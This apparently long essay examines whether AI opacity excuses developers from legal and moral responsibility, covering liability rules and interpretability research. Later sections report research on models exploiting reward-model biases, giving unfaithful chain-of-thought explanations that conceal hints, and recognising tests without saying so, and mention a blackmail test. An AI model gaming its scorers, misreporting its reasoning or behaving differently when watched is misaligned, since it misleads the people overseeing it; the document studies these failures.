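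In *Field Theory*, Nelson (2026) calls opacity "a political and economic strategy" and says that systems are hard to interrogate because commercial incentives make opacity profitable. Her only source for this claim is one of her own lectures, though according to her Harvard abstract, her research covers company statements, media and scholarly literature. Profit is a plausible motive for secrecy about data and test results, but a poor explanation of why nobody can make sense of the parameters that Reflection AI has published.

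Nelson has also compared AI companies to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which sowed doubt among the public, according to Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab's Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (2025). The tobacco industry cast doubt on a link between smoking and cancer that independent scientists had established, whereas independent scientists mostly agree with Amodei that nobody understands how models work. The comparison would fit a company that had found a danger in its own tests and told the public that the risk was unknown. To show that a particular company has done this, a critic needs its documents, not just a general account of the industry's incentives.

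### False claims and true ones

A pretext can be true or false. If a company has measured its model's error rate but says it cannot know the rate, its records will show that the claim is false. But a company can also avoid a question by saying something true about opacity or mathematics that does not answer the question.

Cooper and colleagues describe such a case involving COMPAS, a program that some American courts have used to estimate how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which the program showed no bias. The mathematics was right. If one group has a higher rate of rearrest, a score that means the same level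 of risk for everyone will generally give that group more false alarms. But somebody still had to decide which kind of fairness COMPAS would have.

A claim can be true even when it benefits a company, which critics sometimes overlook. Northpointe benefited from the mathematical result, which is true. AI companies may likewise benefit when the public believes that their models are mysterious, and that belief may be correct. It is more useful to ask whether a company would need to explain its model's parameters to answer the question it faces. It would not need to explain them to say what data it used, what its tests found, or why it released the model in March instead of waiting until June. But the company may not know why the model gave one user a dangerous answer and a thousand others a safe one.

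That leaves some real ignorance, which accusing companies of hiding things does not address. Abungu tries to address it by arguing that developers are responsible for the ignorance as well.

### Whether developers chose the opacity

Abungu builds on *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) and borrows its example of a coffee machine. An engineer can define the machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee, an abstraction that leaves out where the water and beans come from. The abstraction is useful, since nobody can design everything at once, but it also affects who gets the blame. If contaminated water makes someone ill, the definition already implies that the problem lies outside the machine. In the earlier paper *The Legal Construction of Black Boxes*, Selbst argues that drawing such a boundary amounts to claiming that the developer is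 responsible for what is inside the box and the user for what is outside, and that courts should not simply accept the developer's boundary.

Abungu says that developers of large models make a similar choice when they use a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They define the task mathematically, let the training procedure find whatever patterns make the model accurate, and give up the ability to follow those patterns. If they use reinforcement learning, they also give up the ability to specify what the model will do in every situation. Abungu therefore thinks courts should make it easier for injured people to show that a harm was foreseeable.

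One objection is that opacity comes from the complexity of the task, regardless of what engineers choose to leave out. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete, because developers could think harder about what they are abstracting away and ignore fewer known risks. Another objection is that companies spend heavily on interpretability, which suggests that they care about it. Abungu replies that they put performance first and try to understand the model afterwards. A third objection is that the whole industry builds models this way. Abungu answers that courts have sometimes found an entire industry's custom careless. This last reply is the best of the three, because a developer who skips a cheap and effective precaution is careless even if every other developer skips it too.

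But whether a precaution is reasonable depends on the burden it imposes, so it matters whether a developer could have built an equally capable model that people can understand. Abungu suggests decision trees, rule-based systems, shallow neural networks and simpler models that use some of the transformer's methods, but concedes that developers often reject these because they would be less accurate or harder to scale up.

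The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argued that people are often wrong to assume they must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. One example is COMPAS, which can use more than 100 pieces of information about a person to predict rearrest. Rudin and colleagues had a computer search for a short list of rules that would do the same job. The resulting rules predict a rearrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

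Rudin also gave a general reason to expect such results. For many problems, many different models are about equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin was wary of keeping the black box and adding a second program to explain it. If the explanation always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong.

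There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to large language models. The rules that replaced COMPAS use facts that mean something by themselves, like a person's age. A language model's input is a string of words, and a word such as "shot" means different things in a hospital, a bar and a film studio. The rules also make a single yes-or-no prediction, while a language model has to answer questions about tax law, translate poems and correct computer programs. To do all this, it has to store an enormous amount of information. Even if all of Beam's parameters had clear labels, nobody could read them all. Sarkar writes in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanation may never catch up with the growing size of models, but finds this less troubling than it sounds.

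Rudin's general argument does not settle the matter. Even if an interpretable model as capable as Beam is possible, developers cannot choose it while nobody knows how to build it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. It would be odd to say that the manufacturers chose this ignorance, since they had no equally good anaesthetic that anyone understood. But they did choose to sell the drugs, and they were responsible for finding out about doses and side effects.

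The developers of large language models are in much the same position. They chose to build and sell a very capable model knowing that it would be opaque, but they did not turn down an equally capable model that they could understand. "Opacity is a choice" is misleading if it suggests that they did. Abungu's argument therefore depends on whether releasing the opaque model was reasonable.

Rudin's argument does apply to companies that use a language model for a job that a simple model could do. A bank that uses a chatbot to decide who gets a loan, when a one-page scorecard would be as accurate, has chosen opacity. The criticism then applies more to the bank than to the company that trained the chatbot.

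### Human brains are opaque too

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has defended opaque models by comparing them to people. According to Salvaggio, Altman said in Geneva that we do not understand a person's brain neuron by neuron, yet we know that people can follow rules, and we can ask them to explain their thinking. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a complete explanation of a system before trusting it. Patients, for example, let surgeons operate on them without knowing how the surgeons' brains work. Kroll makes the same comparison for a different purpose, to argue that we can scrutinise software without knowing in detail how it works.

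Comparing a model's opacity to that of a surgeon's brain does not help a developer who wants to avoid responsibility. We can tolerate the surgeon's opacity partly because the surgeon can be held responsible. A surgeon who operates while drunk may lose their licence, pay damages or go to prison, and no court needs to understand how their brain works first. A model has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages, so if the developer could blame the model, an injured patient would have nobody to sue.

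Developers can also study a model in ways that nobody can study a brain. They can copy it, ask it the same question 1,000 times, change a parameter and ask again. They can test it in situations that would be dangerous or cruel to stage for a person, and do all this before any customer uses it. They chose its training data, whereas even the strictest parents control only a small part of what their child sees and hears.

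On the other hand, we have much more experience with people. Most of us can guess what a tired or frightened colleague might do, because we have been tired and frightened ourselves. A model can write an excellent legal argument and then support it with a case that does not exist, which would be very strange for a good lawyer. Asking for reasons is also less useful with a model. People often misunderstand their own motives, but a court can cross-examine them and punish them for lying. Salvaggio accepts Altman's suggestion that we can judge a system by the rules it follows, but objects that people outside the industry do not know those rules, because the companies have decided not to disclose them.

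A developer is more like an employer than like a surgeon. A delivery company cannot see inside a new driver's brain, but it can check the driver's licence, provide training and look into complaints, and it may have to pay if the driver injures someone at work. If it knew that a driver sometimes did dangerous things nobody could explain, it would have a strong reason to keep that driver off the road.

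## The view that opacity is real and increases the developer's duty

If a delivery company should keep a driver off the road because nobody can explain the driver's dangerous behaviour, an AI developer may have to take more care with a model because nobody understands it. The developer decides to release the model knowing how little anyone understands it. As *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out, people decide who encounters an AI system and under what conditions.

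A developer who can show that releasing the model was reasonable has a good defence against blame. That defence is weaker against a claim for compensation, because a reasonable decision can injure someone as badly as a careless one.

### Who is to blame and who must pay

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a heart drug, and the patient spends a month in hospital. One developer might have skipped medical tests because they would have delayed the launch. Another might have hired doctors, tried thousands of medical questions and corrected every error the doctors found, but still missed this one. The first developer deserves far more blame, but the patient's hospital bill is the same in both cases.

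*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* argues that blame and compensation require different information. To decide how much to blame a developer, we need to know what it knew, what it could have found out and why it released the model when it did. The evidence is in emails, test plans and meeting minutes. To decide whether the developer must pay under strict liability for an overdose, for example, a court needs to know whether the chatbot's answer caused it and what the injury cost. A saved copy of the conversation and a doctor's testimony might be enough. Neither decision requires anyone to explain the model's parameters.

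A careless developer may also be lucky enough to injure nobody, in which case it deserves blame but owes no compensation.

Opacity makes it harder to compensate people harmed by a model's decision. If a hiring model rejects an applicant, the applicant may not know whether a fault in the model caused the rejection. To find out, someone would have to run the model again with the suspicious detail of the application changed, which requires access to the model.

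Courts sometimes base compensation on blame. In many American states, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, which determines how much that party pays, and a plaintiff who was mostly at fault gets nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies how mock jurors assign fault when generative AI is involved. One factor it considers is whether the victim, the user or the company deploying the system should have prevented the harm because of their role, a promise or an earlier warning. If jurors blamed a patient for ignoring a notice to check all doses with a doctor, the patient could lose some or all of the compensation, so a developer has a financial reason to dispute who was to blame.

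### Rane's foreseeability paradox

In Rane's paradox, ordinary people cannot foresee harmful AI behaviour, and the companies that could discover it have the least incentive to look.

Rane's example of how inhuman a model's mistakes can be is Anthropic's Claude, which stocked an office vending machine with tungsten cubes. Training often leaves the errors that people are worst at noticing, because people rating a model's answers mark down obvious falsehoods but may approve of plausible ones, which training then makes more likely.

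A developer can investigate a model far more thoroughly than its users can. But a test that reveals a danger may delay the launch, and the test report may later help an injured person prove that the developer foresaw the harm. If the developer never ran the test, it can say it did not know about the danger.

Rane wants to remove this advantage through presumptions, which a court or regulator treats as true until someone proves otherwise. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") is a precedent. If something under the defendant's control causes an accident that would not normally happen without carelessness, a court may infer that the defendant was careless and leave them to rebut the inference.

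Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaviour to be less predictable than human behaviour, and AI to be unsuitable for decisions that carry a significant risk of harm. Rane also proposes that regulators presume that people will mistakenly attribute human qualities to AI systems, and that developers need incentives to test their systems and share what they find. A developer could rebut the courts' presumptions by publishing a detailed analysis of its model's behaviour, or by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of real uses. Using the model for a new purpose would require another review.

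Rane imagines a hiring model that never picks student athletes, people with red hair or applicants from a particular zip code. American law protects none of these groups from discrimination, so the maker has no duty to test for such patterns, and a rejected athlete has no grounds to sue. Under Rane's presumptions, the maker would still have a reason to look for these patterns and to warn employers about any it could not remove.

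The proposal is better than the description of current practice used to support it. Rane writes that the makers of the main closed-source models don't disclose any tests of how their systems could go wrong. But Anthropic published the blackmail test that Salvaggio criticises, so some companies look for dangers and report them. These companies still choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and that is a good reason to want independent testers.

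Rane's suggestion that disclosing a danger beforehand should reduce a developer's responsibility for an accident is less clearly right. It seems fair to a customer who read the disclosure and bought the product anyway, but a pedestrian never agreed to the risk. Rane would require the company to show that it had given the pedestrian enough warning, perhaps with a label on the car, though a label would do little to help someone already in the car's path.

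The presumption against AI in harmful areas is also hard to apply to a general chatbot. People ask chatbots about drug doses and child custody whether or not the developer intended this, so almost any chatbot would fall under the presumption.

### What it costs a developer to look

A simple calculation shows when a developer profits from not knowing about a fault. Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 10% chance of containing a certain dangerous fault. Left unfixed, the fault would cause $100 million of harm. Tests that are certain to find it cost $2 million, and fixing it costs another $5 million.

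Without tests, the expected harm is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. With tests, the expected cost is $2 million plus 10% of $5 million, or $2.5 million. Testing therefore saves society $7.5 million on average. Whether it saves the developer anything depends on the law:

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without tests | With tests | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $2.5 million | Test |
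| Negligence, if victims can always prove that the developer should have tested | $10 million | $2.5 million | Test |
| Negligence, if victims can never prove it | $0 | $2.5 million | Do not test |

In the last case, the developer would not run the tests even if they were free, because it would have to fix any fault they found.

Real cases lie between the last two rows. If victims have a 40% chance of proving that the developer should have tested, not testing costs the developer $4 million on average, so it tests. If their chance is 20%, not testing costs $2 million on average, so it takes the risk. The break-even point is 25%. Negligence law therefore does not always produce Rane's paradox, but the paradox becomes more likely as carelessness becomes harder to prove. With an opaque model, victims may struggle to show which test would have revealed the fault.

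Economists have reached similar conclusions in more general models. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) describes two papers from 1992, one by Steven Shavell and one by Shavell and Louis Kaplow. Both found that strict liability leads uninsured companies to learn as much about their risks as is best for society. Shavell found that the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details, including whether courts consider the decision to investigate. Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence could lead companies to investigate too much, since a company that meets the standard of care escapes liability.

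The two rules also differ when tests are imperfect, as they are with large models. Suppose the tests catch the fault only half the time. A developer that runs them still spends $2 million on them and an average of $250,000 on repairs, and the faults it misses cause an average of $5 million of harm. Under negligence, the developer pays only the $2.25 million because it took reasonable care, and the victims bear the $5 million. Under strict liability, it pays the full $7.25 million. If it expects to earn $6 million from the model before these costs, it will release the model under negligence but not under strict liability.

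Strict liability thus exposes developers to financial liability for releasing a model, even if they were careful. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* explains that strict liability encourages people to change how much of a risky activity they do and what form it takes, though neither it nor negligence reliably produces the best outcome, even in theory. This incentive matters most for models that remain dangerous after careful testing.

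### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger injures a neighbour, its owner has to pay, however good the fence was. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems as such an activity. Opacity would then count against the developer, because the doctrine covers activities that nobody can make safe by being careful.

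Weil thinks negligence is inadequate because the injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law "do not release the model" does not count as one. If nobody knew how to make the model safe, the injured person has no precaution to identify. A developer could therefore benefit from the whole field's ignorance as well as its own.

Product liability may not help either. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), courts adopted strict liability for defective products in the mid-twentieth century because injured customers struggled to prove that manufacturers had been careless. But for design defects, courts have moved back towards negligence, and customers now have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Victims who complain of opacity will have trouble meeting this test, because nobody knows how to build an equally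 capable language model that people can understand. They have a better chance if they complain that the chatbot lacked a filter for drug doses. *Law Proofing the Future* suggests treating AI harms more like manufacturing defects, for which liability is still strict.

The comparison with tigers suits an agent that can operate laboratory equipment or a power grid much better than a program that summarises emails, which is unlikely to injure anyone. Courts would also have to decide whether the activity is uncommon, since many people use AI but very few companies train the most advanced models. The doctrine concerns physical harm, so it would not help someone whom a chatbot falsely accused of a crime.

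### Damages for harm that has not happened

Even strict liability cannot make a company pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves no working courts, so developers would ignore the largest risks they create. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes.

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe through the same weakness. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the company could pay for the accident but could pay nothing towards the catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected cost is $10 million a year. To make the company take this into account, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the accident, because the accident happens on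 average only once in 100 years.

The calculation is logical, but its result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the extra damages should be $100 billion. If it is 1 in 10 million, they should be $10 million. The opacity that justifies the damages also makes their proper size hard to determine, and a jury would have little to guide it.

Weil acknowledges several other obstacles. Courts currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that did not occur. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to change this. Companies might also prevent the small accidents that trigger the damages without reducing the larger risk. To avoid this, Weil would allow the damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the accident would also make the catastrophe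 less likely. The scheme would also do little about a catastrophe that comes without smaller accidents first.

For companies that underestimate the danger or do not expect such accidents, Weil proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer would cover it at a price the developer could afford.

These limits are a reason to doubt the broader claim of *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024). Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see lawsuits mainly as a stopgap until governments introduce proper regulation. Strict liability looks like a good way to make developers test for ordinary harms. But for catastrophes, it requires a court to estimate a risk that a specialist regulator would also struggle to assess, and the court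 can do so only after somebody has been hurt.

### Lost products and empty pockets

Strict liability might keep useful models off the market. In the example with imperfect tests, the developer expected to earn $6 million and pay $7.25 million in damages, so it did not release the model. If customers would have gained another $20 million beyond what they paid, society loses a valuable product. The developer could raise its price to cover the damages, but this works less well if many of the people who benefit, such as users of a free chatbot, pay nothing. A negligence rule would allow the release, but it would leave a few injured people to bear the losses from a product that benefits everyone else.

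One compromise is to apply strict liability selectively. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) objects to imposing it on all AI harms, but accepts that it is tempting because neural networks are hard to prove defective. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser is a poor candidate for strict liability because nearly all of its clients lose money together when the stock market crashes, and the developer can neither prevent the crash nor insure against it. A chatbot that gives wrong drug doses is a much better candidate, since its developer can reduce the errors and they are unlikely to injure all its users at once.

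Another objection is that customers would pay for the same protection twice. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, notes that many injured people already have health insurance. If the developer also has to insure against their hospital bills, it will pass the cost on in its prices. The people the rule protects could end up worse off unless the gain in safety exceeds the extra cost of insurance. This is a serious argument about hospital bills, but it is weaker for losses that few people insure against and for people without health insurance.

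A company may also be unable to pay full damages. If the developer in the first example has only $20 million, it cannot lose more than that, so a 10% chance of disaster costs it $2 million on average. Testing costs $2.5 million, so the developer will skip the tests even under strict liability.

Compulsory insurance would get more victims paid, but it might not make developers more careful. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can reduce the incentive to investigate under both strict liability and negligence. A company that has not tested its product can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. A cautious company may prefer not to test, because it would face higher costs if it found the product unusually dangerous. They cite a study that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had to pay damages with their own money. But insurers tend to raise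 premiums for customers with bad records, which restores some of the incentive. Weil's proposal therefore depends on insurers requiring tests before they cover a model.

Developers of open-weight models have the strongest complaint. They often give their models away, so they have no sales revenue to pay premiums, and they cannot recall the copies. Rane limits the duty to investigate to the makers of closed-source systems, whose behaviour outsiders cannot examine as thoroughly. But outsiders' ability to test a model does not help a person it has injured. It would be fairer to hold the developer liable for harm from the model as released, and to make anyone who deliberately removes its safeguards pay for the resulting harm. That leaves hard cases, such as a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records and accidentally makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

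### What developers owe besides money

The patient who took the overdose may want more than compensation. Strict liability lets a developer pay without admitting fault, and the patient may never learn why the developer thought the chatbot was ready for release.

Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would not blame the driver, but we would be appalled if he called it bad luck and drove on. Kiener says that the driver owes the family an answer because he caused a kind of harm that he had a duty to guard against. He should acknowledge his part, explain what precautions he took and perhaps apologise. Most philosophers would not count this as moral responsibility, because the accident does not reflect badly on the driver's judgement. Kiener offers this kind of responsibility as the best explanation of why driving on would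 be wrong, but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

A developer can give this kind of answer even when the model is opaque, since Kiener does not require a detailed technical explanation. The problem of many hands makes it harder to decide who should answer, because each contributor can assume that someone else will speak to the family. A company could avoid this by making one senior person responsible for answering. That person could tell the patient what the company had tested, why it released the chatbot and what it has changed since. They might also have to say that nobody at the company knows why the chatbot gave that dose.

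## How much of a model's inner working can be explained

When a company says that nobody knows why its chatbot recommended an overdose, it matters whether anyone could have found out. The argument that opacity excuses developers starts from the claim that engineers cannot predict the effect of individual parameters, which is still true of most parameters. But researchers can explain more about the inside of a model than this claim suggests, partly because they have learned to study units larger than single parameters.

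### Parameters that a model cannot do without

Super weights are the main exception. In 2024 Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single one could wreck a language model with billions of parameters, so an engineer who knows where one is can at least predict the effect of deleting it.

Knowing that a model needs a super weight is much less than knowing what that parameter does. If someone cuts a wire under a car's bonnet and the engine won't start, they learn that the car needs the wire, but not whether it powers the fuel pump or carries a signal from the ignition. They could make a better guess if only the left indicator had stopped working. Deleting a super weight does such general damage that it gives few clues about what the parameter does.

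Finding a super weight does not give engineers a convenient way to control the model either. Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for spikes in a model's internal activity, mostly in the Llama and OLMo families. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* describes later, failed attempts to train OLMo by adjusting only these parameters or their neighbours.

### Why a neuron can have several meanings

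Researchers study neurons more often than parameters. A neuron in a language model is a small calculation that, roughly speaking, multiplies many incoming numbers by parameters, adds the results and outputs one number, its activation. Unlike the parameters, activations change with every word, so a researcher can collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common.

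Often they seem to have nothing in common. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept a neuron of its own. A toy model with two neurons can store three concepts like this:

| Concept in the text | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
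|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rabbits | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chocolate | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A text about rabbits produces the activations −0.5 and 0.87. To check for a concept, a later part of the model can multiply each activation by the matching number in that concept's row and add the two products. For rabbits, this gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. For Texas it gives −0.5, and for chocolate 0.25 − 0.76, which is also about −0.5. Only the result for rabbits is above zero, so the model can distinguish the concepts. But a researcher who sees only neuron 1's activation of −0.5 cannot tell whether the text is about rabbits or chocolate.

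The arrangement fails if a text mentions rabbits, chocolate and Texas together, because the activations then cancel out to zero. This rarely matters, since few texts mention all three. The arrangement also makes individual parameters hard to label, because a parameter that multiplies the activation of neuron 1 affects how the model handles all three subjects.

### Tracing an answer through the model

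If concepts are spread across neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a more readable replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The replacement uses 30 million features instead of neurons, and only a few are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to a single recognisable concept, and the researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they then calculate which features strengthened or weakened which others, discard the weak connections and group similar features together. This produces a diagram of a circuit, a set of connected features that does a particular job.

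One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed correctly with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might have worked out the state first. The diagram showed both:

1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together activated features for saying "Austin".
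4. A weaker shortcut led from Dallas directly to Austin, without going through Texas.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to check it against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the name-a-capital features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They found the features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they ran the original prompt again and replaced the Texas features with the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

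Researchers changed the inside of a model and correctly predicted how its output would change, which directly challenges the claim that opacity excuses developers from responsibility. They could not have done this by choosing a parameter at random, but it does not require understanding every parameter.

Attempts to explain a model's inner working do not always succeed. Researchers looked for features representing possible last words, such as "rabbit", that were active before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. They found them in only about half of the poems they examined. When they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" while Claude wrote 25 other poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time.

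The method can also reveal faults. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in a scoring system, including a supposed tendency to reward chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "chocolate". Features for the biases were active in every conversation, even when the biases were irrelevant. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "vegetables".

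### How much the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in those cases they uncovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so each diagram includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also uses the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, without explaining them. If the important step is choosing which earlier words to use, the diagram will miss it.

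The quarter is a rough estimate for one model and one set of prompts, most of them short. The chance that a developer could explain why a chatbot recommended an overdose after a long conversation may well be lower. The method also takes time. According to the researchers, when it works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours, and checking it takes longer. A company could spend that time on an answer that put someone in hospital, but not on millions of ordinary conversations.

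Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important computations, so finding no problem is only weak evidence that a model is safe. A developer who has traced some circuits and found nothing alarming cannot claim to have ruled out a dangerous fault.

### Goodfire's case for readable neurons

In late 2026 researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued that the field had been too pessimistic about interpreting neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examines InceptionV1, an early image model with a neuron that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Such neurons persuaded many researchers, including Cammarata, that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now blames design problems in that model and weak research tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training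 data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata calls the claim that this holds for neural networks in general a working hypothesis.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depended mostly on a small share of the activations. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responded mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

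Researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model, given only a description, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This was an easy test because the alternative was random text, and a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from a random one. A harder test was to remove a neuron and use its description to simulate the missing activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

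These results make superposition look like less of an obstacle than it did in 2025, at least in some models, but they are new and disputed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks in which OpenAI considered buying or working with Goodfire, so Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) praised the research but noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their models, whose architectures are secret. The blogger thought it reasonable to expect that some of it would.

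If Goodfire is right about all large models, an engineer could predict that removing the Colorado neuron would harm what the model writes about Colorado, even though most of the thousands of parameters that feed into the neuron would have no labels of their own. Explaining an overdose would still be difficult. Similarly, someone who knows every bank employee's job would still have to find out who talked to whom to explain why the bank approved a particular bad loan.

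### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model how it reached an answer would be much easier than examining its inner workings. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps towards the answer, and will also explain an answer afterwards on request. Researchers have tested how far these explanations can be trusted.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One produced an estimate of about 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn to add this way, and the training data is presumably full of such explanations. The model learned to explain a different method from the one it used, and nothing in its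 training required the two to match.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a written explanation as faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer. The steps it gives must have affected the answer, and it must include every causally important factor. Barez and colleagues also want the steps to follow proper standards of reasoning, but they do not apply this strictly, since a model that reasons badly can still describe its reasoning accurately.

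In experiments, explanations often fail these tests. In one, researchers gave two early models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often switched their own answers to that position, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. They justified their wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the position. In another experiment, researchers put the answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

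A model's answer also does not always depend on the reasoning steps it writes out. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct length, 13, in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got the wrong answer. In another example, researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

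Some researchers think these experiments make written reasoning look worse than it is. A model may use a hint without mentioning it and still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. The models in these experiments also had little need to write anything down, because the questions were easy or the answer was in the prompt. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out the intermediate steps, just as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. The written steps are then part of the calculation, and someone who reads them can learn a good deal. Barez and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers keep monitoring written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they object to treating it as an explanation without further checks.

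The researchers also tried to measure how common this mistake is. They had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers that involved chains of thought, and it classed 21.7% as relying on the written reasoning to reflect what happened inside the model being studied. That figure is probably too high. A person checked a random sample of 100 papers, which at that rate would include about 22 classed this way, and disagreed with ten of those classifications. The figures for sensitive fields are more trustworthy because the researchers checked them by hand. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers relied on written reasoning in this way.

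For the patient who took an overdose, this means that investigators can use the chatbot's own account as a lead but should not treat it as proof of how the model produced the dose. If the chatbot wrote that the dose came from a standard reference book, an investigator could delete that line, run the model again and see whether the dose changed.

Barez and colleagues worry that their findings could give developers a reason to disclaim responsibility for misleading output. But they argue that once people know a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, this is a foreseeable risk that developers have to disclose and try to reduce. The argument is convincing for a company that advertises its chatbot's reasoning as a reason to trust it, because that company can hardly say later that everybody knew the reasoning was unreliable.

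### Translating a model's activity into text

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can try to read its activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the model they wanted to study to translate its activations into text. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of them. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry much of the information in the activations.

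Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In some tests, the translated activations indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. This is useful because Amodei worries that a deceptive model may behave well during testing.

The tool's obvious weakness is that training does not directly reward true descriptions. If the two copies came to use "a rainy day" as a code for something else, the reconstruction could be excellent even though the description was wrong. In practice, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods. But an investigator who had only the description would not know whether to believe it.

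Another technique, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes to the activations in the middle of a model would affect its later output, and uses these estimates to list the concepts present at that point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that is better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They present it as an early, informal result.

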